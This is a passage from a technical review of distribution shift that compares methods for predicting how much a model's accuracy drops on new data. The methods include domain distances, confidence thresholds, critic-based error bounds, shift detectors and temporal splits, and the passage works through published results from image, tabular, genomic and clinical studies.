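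Detectors of AI-written text show a similar lack of connection between distance and loss of accuracy, over more shifts. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors on text from language models other than the one they had trained on, and compared the loss of accuracy with distances between the texts' internal features. The rank correlation between distance and loss is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For one of the distances, it was −0.37 and −0.32 on two collections of text. If anything, losses tended to be smaller on more distant texts, though neither result was statistically significant.

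### From artificial to natural shifts

Fitting a line that predicts the drop in accuracy from the distance requires labelled examples of shifts. Labelled natural shifts are scarce, but artificial ones are easy to make by blurring images or adding noise. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, asked whether a line fitted to artificial shifts would also work on natural ones.

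They took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted the line on corrupted versions of its images. They then predicted accuracy on other types of corruption, on natural shifts such as newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions, and on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that its makers chose because classifiers get them wrong. The table shows average errors in percentage points over a dozen types of network.

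| Prediction of target accuracy | New corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source accuracy | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence on target | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Line fitted to PAD | below 7.6 | about 23 | above 47.6 |
| Line fitted to fall in confidence | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

Across types of corruption, nearly every distance predicted the drop in accuracy well. The Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of internal features, predicted it as accurately as the fall in confidence did. On natural shifts, however, PAD was not clearly better than assuming that accuracy would not change, and the other distances were no better than taking the model's average confidence as its accuracy.

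This is probably because images at the same distance were no longer equally hard to recognize. Blur and noise remove information from an image, so stronger corruption increases the feature distance and also makes the object harder to recognize. A sketch can be far from any photograph in style but still be easy to recognize, while an awkward angle can make the subject of a new photograph hard to recognize even when the style is close.

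The fall in average confidence predicted the drop in accuracy more reliably. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80% on the source, and its confidence falls to 75% on the target. Using confidence directly as the estimate of accuracy gives 75%. Subtracting the 15-point fall from the source accuracy gives 65%, which is right if the network is still overconfident by 10 points. This subtraction, with no fitted line, had an average error of 7.2 points on natural shifts. Fitting a line reduced the average error to 5.0 points, because the line can account for accuracy falling faster than confidence.

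Confidence works here because it comes from the task model. A change that does not affect the model's predictions will not affect its confidence either, as with the irrelevant tags in the reviews. But the method fails if accuracy falls and confidence does not. In the earlier example of groups A and B, accuracy dropped by 20 points while confidence stayed the same. On ImageNet-A, an extreme case, the best prediction was off by 39 points, and by 29 when Guillory and colleagues fitted the line to natural shifts instead.

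The choice of labelled shifts also mattered for networks whose training included artificial distortions, which made them unusually robust to corruption. For these networks, the line fitted to corrupted images helped much less on natural shifts, and for one network it didn't help at all. A fitted line depends on both the model and the kind of shift, so it may not hold when either changes.

### Distances between countries

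Work from 2026 replaces single-purpose domain classifiers with distances built on large pretrained models. Results are better in some settings, but the correlation between distance and drop still varies widely.

*OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained in one country and used in another. Its measure, GeoSpOT, uses optimal transport to match the source points with the target points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. That distance can reflect how different two images look, how far apart the places are, or both. To compare places, the paper used either distance over the Earth's surface or features from GeoCLIP, a network that learned from geotagged photographs to turn a latitude and longitude into a description of what that place is like.

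For every pair of countries, the experiments compared the distance with the percentage loss in accuracy relative to a model trained in the target country. Using that model as the baseline removes differences in difficulty between target countries. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation on four data sets. Larger distances tended to go with larger losses on all four.

| Distance based on | Flickr photographs | Flickr captions | Satellite images | Photographs of common objects |
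|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image or text features | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| GeoCLIP location features | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Both of these | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Distance over the Earth's surface | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Plain geographic distance was the weakest predictor on almost every data set. Many pairs of countries are equally far apart, but a model transfers much better between some pairs than others. Even the best measure explained only 56% of the variation in losses between countries for Flickr photographs, and 15% for photographs of common objects.

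A ranking this rough can still help in choosing training data. With a budget of 2,000 Flickr photographs, picking the source countries by GeoSpOT gave higher accuracy in China, Brazil and the United States than picking them at random. For the United States, the method chose Canada first. For Brazil, its selection included Argentina and Colombia but also Portugal and France.

The location features need only coordinates, so a user can estimate a distance before collecting any target data. A forecaster also lacks target data, but the method works because GeoCLIP has already learned from photographs taken around the world, and nobody can pretrain a network on photographs from future years.

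### Distances in learned features

*TabMF* (2026) trains a model to represent a whole table of data as a single point. On nine prediction tasks from TableShift, a test set for shifts in tabular data, the distance between the source and target points had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the published average drop in accuracy. A second version of the model reached 0.917, and the best older method reached 0.850. With only nine tasks, a rough 95% interval for the first figure runs from about 0.7 to 0.99, so the relation is probably real but the ranking of methods is uncertain. The result is still notable because differences between the tasks ought to make a common relation harder to find.

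Other new measures have been less consistent. *RADAR* (Cadet, Nowak and Chin, 2026) measures how the representation of each input moves from layer to layer of a pretrained network, and compares these movements within and between domains. The goal is to predict how much a model gains when data from another domain are added to its target training data. This gain is related to the drop of a fixed model but is not the same, since extra data can help even if they come from a distant domain.

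Cadet and colleagues compared RADAR and seven other measures with a simple baseline, the distance between the average features of the two domains. RADAR ranked the domains better than the other seven measures in six of ten combinations of data set and network. In three of the ten it did worse than the baseline, and in one of those three all eight measures did. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, RADAR came last with one network and seventh with another. The researchers suggest that RADAR works best when domains either blend smoothly into each other or separate cleanly, and that PACS lies in between. If so, a user would have to know which case applies before trusting the ranking.

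Training can also reverse the distance, making it smaller for target data than for source data. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) examined networks that classify skin lesions. The source was ISIC, a collection of images taken through a dermatoscope (a lighted magnifier for examining skin). The target was PAD-UFES, a set of clinical photographs taken with smartphones (the "PAD" here is unrelated to proxy-A distance). Tran computed the Mahalanobis distance from each image's features to the nearest class average in the source. To be a useful warning signal, this distance should be larger for the smartphone photographs than for the ISIC images.

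In all 13 trained versions of the network, the median distance was smaller for the new domain, smartphone photographs, than for unseen images from the source. The median squared distances were about 8 to 9 for the smartphone photographs and 13 to 14 for the source images. As a detector of the new domain, the distance had an AUC of 0.40, worse than chance. Classifiers trained on the same features to tell the two collections apart reached 0.72 to 0.81, so the features contained a difference that the distance did not capture.

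The networks came from domain-adversarial training, which was designed to make these same two collections look alike, so the finding applies most directly to models adapted to a known target. An ordinary network gave an average AUC of 0.83 with distance-based scores, though it was a single network with a different design. Tran did not measure the loss of accuracy on the new domain, so the audit shows only that a distance can fail to detect a change in the inputs, an easier task than predicting a drop in accuracy.

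### When distance ranks drops well

The covariance formula for covariate shift helps explain the mixed results. A distance reflects only the spread of the density ratio, but the drop also depends on the spread of the model's error across inputs and on the correlation between the error and the ratio. If the model and task stay the same, the spread of the error is fixed, so distance ranks the drops correctly as long as the correlation is similar across shifts.

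A larger distance plausibly means a larger drop when the shifts are related. Each new type of product replaces some familiar words with unfamiliar ones, so a product further from the source usually has more words that the model has not learned. Different strengths of blur behave similarly. The two hospitals, however, had different scanners and stains, and one change happened to hurt the model while the other did not. The spread of the error also varies between tasks, so a PAD of 1.0 can be harmless in one task and serious in another.

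The features also need to be relevant to the task. An irrelevant tag raises PAD without affecting the model, and a random projection lowers PAD by discarding information the model needs. Features from the task model often help, as they did for ordinary reviews, but not if the model was trained to hide the difference between source and target.

Finally, converting a distance into lost accuracy requires labelled past shifts that resemble the shift in question. A hospital with ten years of records could train a model on each early year, test it on later years, and fit the relation between distance and drop. If past PADs of 0.2 and 0.4 went with losses of 1 and 2 points, a straight line would predict a loss of 5 points at a PAD of 1.0. But no past shift in this example was that large, so the prediction assumes that the relation stays linear at larger distances. PAD also reaches its maximum of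 2 whenever the target is fully separable from the source, so the line predicts the same loss for every such target.

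## Estimating the error without labels

Fitting a line that predicts lost accuracy from distance requires labelled examples of earlier shifts, which few users have. Other methods need only the model, some labelled held-out cases from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target. They use the model's predictions on the target inputs, so their estimates can reflect how a shift affects that particular model.

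### When the target accuracy can be known

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on all such methods. Suppose we know the exact source distribution, including outcomes, and the exact distribution of target inputs. We can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if these facts, together with an assumption about the type of shift, leave a single possible p(y|x) in the target. Knowing that p(y|x) would also give us the best possible target model, so estimating a model's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best model.

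The flu example shows why estimating the error requires an assumption about the type of shift. When 5% of source patients have flu, even a patient with a fever probably does not have it, so the most accurate model based on fever alone predicts "no flu" for everyone and has an error of 5%. If the share of patients with a fever rises from 14% to 34%, about 11% of the new patients have flu under covariate shift and 30% under label shift. The model's error equals the share of patients with flu, so it is also about 11% or 30%, even though the source data and target inputs are the same in both cases. A method that estimates the error correctly under one type of shift must therefore be wrong under the other.

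### Average thresholded confidence

The method that Garg and colleagues propose, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps.

1. Run the model on labelled held-out source cases, and record its error and its confidence in each prediction.
2. Find the threshold t at which the share of source cases with confidence below t equals the source error.
3. Run the model on the target inputs. The share with confidence below t is the estimated target error.

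Suppose a model gets eight of ten source cases right, and its confidences, sorted from high to low, are as follows.

| Cases | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.55 |
| Target | 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52 |

The source error is 20%, so the threshold must leave two source cases below it, which a threshold of 0.70 does. Four target cases fall below 0.70, so the estimated target accuracy is 60%. The method used by Guillory and colleagues, which subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy, would give 72%.

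In most tests, Garg and colleagues got their best results by applying temperature scaling first and replacing the highest probability with negative entropy, which takes all the class probabilities into account. On natural shifts of ImageNet, these estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 for estimates based on the fall in confidence.

Errors were much larger when the target contained new subgroups of the same classes, such as dog breeds absent from the training data. The table gives average errors in percentage points on four collections built to test this. The targets with familiar subgroups also differed from the source, for example through blur or noise.

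| Collection | ATC, familiar subgroups | ATC, new subgroups | Fall in confidence, new subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 21.2 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 25.4 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 25.7 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 29.3 |

Labelled shifts helped only partly when they differed in kind from the target shift. On Living-17, fitting a line to labelled shifts with familiar subgroups cut the confidence method's error on new subgroups from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without this fitting.

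### Why the threshold can fail

The threshold is set so that the number of source predictions above it equals the number of right predictions. Some wrong predictions still fall above it, and equally many right ones fall below it. The estimate is correct on the target only if those two numbers are also equal there.

Garg and colleagues study this with a classifier that combines a reliable feature and a shortcut. Suppose the reliable feature adds between 1 and 9 points to the correct class, spread evenly. The shortcut adds 3 points to the correct class in 80% of source cases and 3 points to the wrong class in the other 20%. The model picks the class with more points, and its confidence grows with the margin. It is wrong when the shortcut adds points to the wrong class and the reliable feature adds less than 3 points to the correct one, which happens in a quarter of that 20%, or 5% of all source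 cases.

ATC then sets its threshold at a margin of 1. The cases below it are those where the shortcut misleads and the reliable feature contributes between 2 and 4 points, again a quarter of the misleading cases. If the shortcut misleads in 60% of target cases, the error and the estimate both rise to 15%, as their theorem predicts. But if the reliable feature also weakens, contributing only 1 to 3 points, the model is wrong in every misleading case and the true error is 60%. Only half of those cases have a margin below 1, so ATC estimates the error at 30%.

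ATC can work with an overconfident model. With two classes, temperature scaling does not change the estimate, because it preserves the cases' ranking by confidence. But ATC requires confidence to keep the same relation to correctness on the target, and that relation changes when calibration does not carry over. In the example of groups A and B, any estimate computed from confidence alone stays at 80% while accuracy drops to 60%.

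### Separate thresholds for each class

One correctable problem with ATC is that it uses the same threshold for every class. A network trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident when it predicts those and underconfident when it predicts rare ones, and a single threshold averages over the two. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a separate threshold or temperature for each predicted class, to match the model's accuracy on source data when it predicts that class. The paper's tool, MOVAL, averages several such estimates based on different confidence scores.

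The tool was tested on six tasks under 6,572 conditions, most of them artificial distortions. In the most realistic classification test, a model trained on one collection of skin-lesion images was applied to seven collections from other institutions. Using the model's average confidence as the accuracy estimate gave an error of 20.8 points. The error was 8.3 points with ordinary ATC, 6.0 with a separate ATC threshold for each class, and 3.9 with the full tool. Averaged over the three classification tasks, the tool's error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method.

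Accuracy was easier to estimate than precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. On classification tasks, the tool's precision estimates were off by 24.1 points on average, only slightly better than the 27.3 of the best older method. Changes in class frequency also remained a problem. When the target contained only the two rarest of ten classes, using separate thresholds and temperatures for each class reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be of much use. Li and colleagues also chose a different combination of estimates for each task and metric, so someone with a new task cannot be sure of matching their results.

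Li and colleagues designed the tool for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, with similar patients and the same labelling standards. For more severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small target sample. They suggest treating a large disagreement between the confidence scores as a warning, since it may mean that something other than image acquisition has changed.

### Bounding the error with a critic

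An estimate that is accurate on average can still be too optimistic for a particular shift. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on 11 image collections in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. Excluding networks with domain-adversarial training, ATC overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases, by 8 points on average. Confidence-based estimates also got worse as true accuracy fell, so they were least reliable for the most harmful shifts.

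Rosenfeld and Garg therefore looked for an upper bound on the error. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers h and h′ as

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′),

the share of target inputs on which the two disagree minus the share of source inputs on which they do. If h′ is the true rule, disagreeing with it is the same as making an error, so the target error of h is exactly its source error plus Δ(h, true rule).

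Nobody knows the true rule on the target, so they put a second model, the critic, in its place. Training pushes the critic to agree with h on source inputs and to disagree with it on target inputs, which makes Δ as large as possible. The key assumption is that Δ(h, true rule) is no larger than Δ(h, critic). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, critic) + √[(n_S + 4n_T)·log(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T)],

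where the source error and the discrepancy come from n_S held-out source cases and n_T held-out target inputs. Suppose h has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of source inputs and 35% of target inputs. The bound is then 10% + 30% = 40%, plus the sampling term. With 5,000 cases from each distribution and δ = 0.05, that term is about 0.04. The corresponding term in the 2010 bound was 9.7 for the product reviews.

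This bound improves on the 2010 bound because it applies to only one finished model and one critic, both fixed before anyone looks at the held-out cases. The 2010 bound must hold for every model in a class and takes the worst case over all pairs of models.

The method depends on the assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, computed from either the network's internal features or the scores it gives each class. They argue that even a simple critic should make h look worse than the true rule does, because the critic is trained to make h fail and the true rule is not chosen for that purpose. For more than half of their data sets, they could use the target labels afterwards to confirm the assumption with high probability.

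The bound can still fail if the true rule is complicated. In the example of alternating points on a line, with simple cut-offs as critics, a model that predicts 0 everywhere has no source error. Every cut-off disagrees with the model on almost equal shares of source and target points, so Δ is at most 0.001 and the bound is close to zero, even though the model is wrong on every target point.

The assumption is also doubtful for domain-adversarial networks, which are trained to make source and target features indistinguishable. Any critic can be used as a domain classifier that labels an input "target" if the critic disagrees with h on it and "source" otherwise. On equal numbers of source and target inputs, this classifier is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, which corresponds to a PAD of 2Δ. If the training fully succeeds, no critic can reach a large Δ, even when the model does badly on the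 target.

### Leaving the overlap out

Training rewards the critic for agreeing with h on source inputs and disagreeing on target inputs, so its two goals conflict where source and target overlap. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) found that this makes the critic needlessly pessimistic. In 4,000 small artificial data sets, critics trained the original way began to disagree with h on source inputs as the overlap grew, and they disagreed more than necessary on target inputs.

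Their remedy is to first train a domain classifier that estimates the probability that an input came from the target. They then weight the critic's reward for disagreeing on each target input by that probability. An input that never occurs in the source gets the full weight of 1. One that is equally common in both gets 0.5, and because source cases always keep their full weight, agreement on the source then has more influence.

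The table compares the methods on about 90 combinations of data set, shift and training method, using Mishra and Liu's figures. The gap is the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Coverage is the share of cases in which the estimate did not exceed the true accuracy. The last column covers domain-adversarial networks, which the other columns exclude.

| Method | Gap | Coverage | Coverage, adversarial networks |
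|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 20% |
| Critic on internal features | 28.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.3 | 99% | 75% |
| Same, without the sampling term | 10.0 | 68% | 28% |
| Overlap-aware critic on internal features | 25.4 | 99% | 93% |
| Overlap-aware critic on class scores | 11.9 | 93% | 73% |
| Same, without the sampling term | 9.4 | 49% | 20% |

With class scores, the overlap-aware critic narrows the gap by 3.4 points, but the bound fails in about 7% of cases instead of 1%. Mishra and Liu set δ to 0.01, so a failure rate of about 1% would be acceptable. Without the sampling term, the overlap-aware version gains only 0.6 points and loses 19 points of coverage. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from a less conservative bound.

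The new version also assumes that, within the overlap, the model does no worse on the target than on the source. Mishra and Liu found this roughly true in their artificial data, but shift A in the age-group example violates it. All three age groups occur in both source and target, yet the error rises because the target has more old patients.

Making the older estimates more cautious does not work as well as using the critic's bound. Rosenfeld and Garg scaled or shifted each estimate to reach a chosen coverage on all data sets but one, then tested it on the one left out. Coverage on the left-out data set fell somewhat short of the target, and the estimates were less accurate than the critic's bound.

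### Harmful and benign shifts

Someone monitoring a model may need only an alarm that goes off when a shift harms the model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues built one, CALD, for prior-fitted networks. These networks take the labelled training cases as part of their input and predict new cases without further training, so there is no ordinary way to train a second copy as a critic. CALD instead briefly retrains the network's last few layers (the decoder) and measures how much this interferes with the network's predictions on familiar cases.

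1. Set aside some labelled source cases as an "anchor".
2. Take a batch of other source inputs. Retrain the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchor labels correctly while contradicting the network's original predictions on the batch. Record the final loss on the anchor.
3. Restore the decoder and repeat with new source batches, 50 times in all, to learn the normal range of anchor losses.
4. Do the same with a batch of target inputs. Raise an alarm if the anchor loss falls in the lowest 5% of the normal range.

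A low loss is a warning sign because it is easier to reach on unfamiliar inputs, where the network is less certain and the decoder can contradict it with little effect on the decoder's own predictions on the anchor. Contradicting the network on familiar inputs makes those anchor predictions worse.

The tests covered 14 data sets and two networks, TabPFN and TabICL, with 15 other detectors for comparison. Nguyen and colleagues called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones. They set every detector to raise false alarms about 5% of the time when the data had not shifted. The table averages the detectors' results over the seven data sets of each kind.

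| Detector | Correct alarm on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth (based on gradients) | 76% | 64% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| H-divergence | 89% | 9% |

The two distances in the last rows detect harmful shifts mostly because they react to nearly every shift, including benign ones. CALD with TabICL has the best balance, but it still raised an alarm in 43% of trials on benign shifts, and its advantage over the network's own highest probability is modest. CALD with TabPFN did no better than that probability, which is a much simpler score.

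Some of the false alarms are debatable. Accuracy on the bank-marketing data fell by 4.4 points, just under the cut-off, and CALD raised an alarm in at least 98% of trials, which many banks would want. CALD failed more clearly on the diabetes data, where accuracy rose by 2.3 points and it still raised an alarm more than 90% of the time. On the income data, where accuracy also rose, CALD correctly raised no alarm.

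These results are mixed because the model's accuracy changes only when it receives inputs it gets wrong more or less often, while the anchor loss can respond to a change anywhere in the input distribution. In an artificial test, Nguyen and colleagues shifted the inputs along the boundary between two classes, which does not reduce accuracy. A shift of 0.7 standard deviations rarely caused an alarm, but a shift of 2.1 did.

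Their theorem shows that a shift lowers the expected anchor loss, but it covers only extreme shifts, in which the network's internal features for the new inputs have almost nothing in common with those for the anchor. By their estimates, none of the ten benchmarks they tested met this condition. They then measured the interference directly. On nine of the ten benchmarks, contradicting the network on shifted inputs interfered less with the anchor than contradicting it on source inputs. The mechanism therefore seems real at moderate shifts, but the evidence for it there is experimental.

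A separate result limits the false alarm rate when nothing has changed to 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee requires fixed settings, but the main comparison used known shifted data to choose the learning rate, so the guarantee does not apply to those figures. A learning rate fixed in advance gave similar average detection.

### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

All these methods use only labelled source cases, target inputs and the model. A pure concept shift changes none of these, so the methods cannot detect one.

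Suppose 10% of patients have a fasting glucose between the old and new thresholds for diabetes, both before and after the 1997 change. A model that was always right in 1996 is wrong about those 10% in 1998. Its confidences have the same distribution as before, so ATC still estimates an error of zero. Every critic disagrees with the model equally often in both years, so Δ is zero and the error bound is just the sampling term. A detector like CALD raises an alarm only as often as it would by chance. In Mishra and Liu's general version of the bound, which adds the joint error λ, λ would be 10% and the bound would hold, but measuring λ requires labels from 1998.

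Few labels are needed. If the model is wrong about 10% of patients, a random sample of 30 new diagnoses has a 96% chance of containing at least one of its errors. A hospital can collect those diagnoses once the new definition is in force, but a forecaster working in 1996 could not.

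## Evidence from later data and systems in use

A forecaster has no labels from next year but usually has labels from several past years. A temporal split provides a realistic test by treating one of those past years as the present. The forecaster trains the model on the data that existed by then and measures its error on the years that followed.

The usual random split sets aside test cases from every year. With hospital records from 2015 to 2024, it tests the model on some 2024 patients after training on other 2024 patients. In use, the model will be applied to patients from 2025 after training on nothing later than 2024, so the random split doesn't test how changes between those periods affect its performance. A temporal split could train the model on records from 2015 to 2021 and test it on records from 2022 to 2024.

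Random and time-based splits can give noticeably different results even within one hospital. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* describes a model that predicts which cancer patients feel uncertain about their illness. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, was 0.724 on a random held-out sample and 0.663 on patients from a later period. In the later group, the model also underestimated risk for patients at low to moderate risk.

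### Wild-Time

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) took six tasks from five data sets and split the data for each by time. For example, they trained a network to predict the sex of American high-school students from yearbook portraits taken before 1970, and tested it on later portraits. For satellite images, the training data ended in 2015 and the test data came from 2016 and 2017.

To check whether the later cases were simply harder, they also trained a second model on data from all years and tested it on the same cases. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for deaths in hospital, where it gives the AUC multiplied by 100.

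| Task | In-sample | Later years, trained on the past | Later years, trained on all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Readmission within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Category of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Subject of a research paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

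The last column is close to the scores a random split would have given for the later years. For deaths in hospital, that column shows 91.0, while a model trained only on past data would have scored 72.9.

Yao and colleagues conclude that harder cases do not explain the drop on any of the six tasks, but this holds for only five. On the readmission task, adding later training data lowered accuracy by four points. Either the later patients were harder to predict, or the results were too noisy to tell, since accuracy on this task varied by about three points between training runs. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-sample score.

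The benchmark compared 13 training methods, some of which look for features whose relation to the outcome stays the same over time. None was consistently better than ordinary training.

These results cannot show how often models decay, because Yao and colleagues only accepted data sets in which performance fell substantially and gradually. Even in these data sets, the decline was not always steady. Models did better on yearbook portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, although the earlier portraits were closer in time to the training data.

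### Do more accurate models decay faster?

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, split the data at every possible cut-off year instead of just one. For each cut-off, they trained each model on all data up to that year and tested it on every year. The yearbook portraits gave 104 cut-offs between 1905 and 2013 for each of 21 networks. A network's decay is its average accuracy on held-out portraits from the last year of its training period, minus its average accuracy on later years.

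Convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image, were the most accurate in-sample but lost the most points. A small fully connected network, whose design does not encode which pixels are neighbours, lost the fewest. Holzinger and Colletti also tested pretrained networks with frozen weights, training only a simple classifier on their output. These were less accurate than the convolutional networks but lost fewer points.

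They conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust in use, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Guessing would be right about half the time on this task, so a model that starts at 69% can lose much less accuracy than one that starts at 93% before it does no better than guessing. The last column below gives each model's loss as a share of its original advantage over guessing.

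| Network | In-sample accuracy | Accuracy on later years | Points lost | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| Small fully connected | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

By this measure the convolutional network was no less stable than the others. It was also the most accurate of the 21 networks on later years, so choosing a network by in-sample accuracy would have worked well.

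Results were similar for models that predict the star rating of Amazon reviews. A recurrent network, which reads the words in order, had a squared error of 0.68 in-sample and 0.80 on later reviews. A simpler network that ignores word order went from 0.77 to 0.84, so the recurrent network's error rose more but was still lower. Among models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, the ranking reversed on later reviews. The recurrent network's error rose from 0.79 to 1.07, while the error of the largest network that ignores word order rose from 0.84 to 0.97.

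On a third task, predicting the subject of a research paper, most models lost only about three points of AUC. However, the temporal split was not strict. Every text model used a pretrained language model to represent the words, and some of these came out in 2019 or later, so a classifier trained on labels up to 2005 could draw on a representation learned from much more recent text. Any evaluation that uses a modern pretrained model to simulate forecasting from a past date has this problem, and is likely to overestimate how well the model will perform on data from after its pretraining.

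### Harder years and outdated models

Some models in the yearbook experiment were more accurate on later portraits. The large convolutional network trained on portraits up to 1978 correctly classified 85.9% of held-out portraits from 1978 and 91.4% of later ones, probably because portraits from the late 1970s were unusually hard to classify. If so, the difference between in-sample and later accuracy is a poor measure of how outdated a model is, because it also depends on how hard the portraits from each period are to classify.

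Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by comparing an old model with a reference model trained on data from the target year itself. Their temporal adaptation score is

average accuracy of the old model on later years ÷ average accuracy of the reference models on the same years.

A score of 100% means that the old model did as well as the newly trained ones, however hard the later years were.

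For one method on the yearbook portraits, accuracy around 1970 fell from about 99% in-sample to 77% on later years. The score, which is accuracy on later years divided by the reference models' accuracy, was about 90%, which implies that the reference models reached roughly 86%. About 13 of the 22 points lost therefore came from harder portraits and 9 from an outdated model. On satellite images, ordinary training gave 31.9% in-sample and 25.7% on later years, a gap of about 6 points. The score of 74.6% implies that the reference models reached about 34%, so the loss from using an outdated model was about 9 points, larger than the gap.

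The reference model's performance depends on the number of images from its year as well as on difficulty. A year with few images gives a weak reference model, which makes older models look better than they are. The method also caps the ratio at 100%, which hides the reference's weakness when an older model beats it.

Iovine and colleagues also measured how many years pass before accuracy on satellite images clearly changes. They found that it took about six years for most methods, which they interpret as a common limit on adaptation. However, this number mostly reflects the test's design, because they followed each model for at most six years and recorded a seven if no clear change had appeared by then. For one method, they recorded a seven for eight of the ten training years.

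### A collapse across five days

The label can also change. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, studied human cells engineered to produce Cas13d, an enzyme that researchers direct at chosen RNA molecules to destroy them. The study had no direct measurements of how well this worked, so it labeled each of about 252,000 RNA transcripts with a proxy, the change in the transcript's abundance between day 2 and day 7 after the cells began producing the enzyme. The inputs described each transcript's abundance on one day.

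The table gives R² for ridge regression, a form of linear regression. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means they are worse. The last column comes from a check that used separate transcripts for building the labels and for testing.

| Training inputs | Test inputs | R², original labels | R², recomputed labels |
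|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cell line, day 2 | Same line, day 2 | 0.356 | 0.051 |
| Leukaemia cell line, day 2 | Kidney cell line, day 2 | 0.331 | −0.227 |
| Kidney cell line, day 2 | Same line, day 7 | −0.145 | 0.006 |

With the original labels, the model predicted well in another cell line but failed completely on data from five days later. Two more flexible types of model also failed, with R² values of −0.155 and −0.322. Shoeibi and colleagues attribute this to "supervision drift", a change in how the inputs relate to the proxy label.

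A simpler explanation is that the label is the day-7 abundance minus the day-2 abundance, so any chance error that raises a day-2 reading also lowers the label. If the day-2 reading were just the day-7 reading plus random noise, the label would be that noise with its sign reversed. It would correlate negatively with the day-2 inputs and not at all with the day-7 inputs. The correlations in the study were −0.468 and −0.001, respectively.

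Leakage from the label raises the day-2 results and disappears by day 7, whereas Shoeibi and colleagues argue that it would have raised the day-7 results. According to their list of data sources, the laboratory method also changed, from messenger-RNA sequencing for both day-2 samples to total-RNA sequencing for the day-7 sample. A label that partly measures the difference between the two methods could easily carry over between cell lines measured in the same way.

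They report that the recomputed labels give the same overall pattern, but their figures do not clearly show it. Accuracy had little room to fall, and transfer to another cell line was worse than transfer across time. The study illustrates well how a proxy label can produce an impressive in-sample score that is a poor guide to performance on other data, but it is weak evidence that the passage of time caused the poor performance.

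### Clinical models over a decade

Hospitals routinely record outcomes, so medicine has some of the longest records of how prediction models' performance changes over time. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven kinds of model for predicting death within 30 days of admission and hospital-acquired acute kidney injury, using admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals.

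The kidney injury models were trained on admissions from 2003 and tested on data up to 2012. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the AUC stayed around 0.75 throughout, but every model increasingly overestimated risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Because of that fall alone, a model that kept predicting the old average would overestimate risk by about a quarter.

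A model's AUC can stay high while its calibration fails, because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If every patient's risk halves, the order stays the same but every prediction is twice as high as it should be. This matters when a doctor treats everyone above a fixed predicted risk, say 10%, because patients whose true risk is just over 5% would now qualify.

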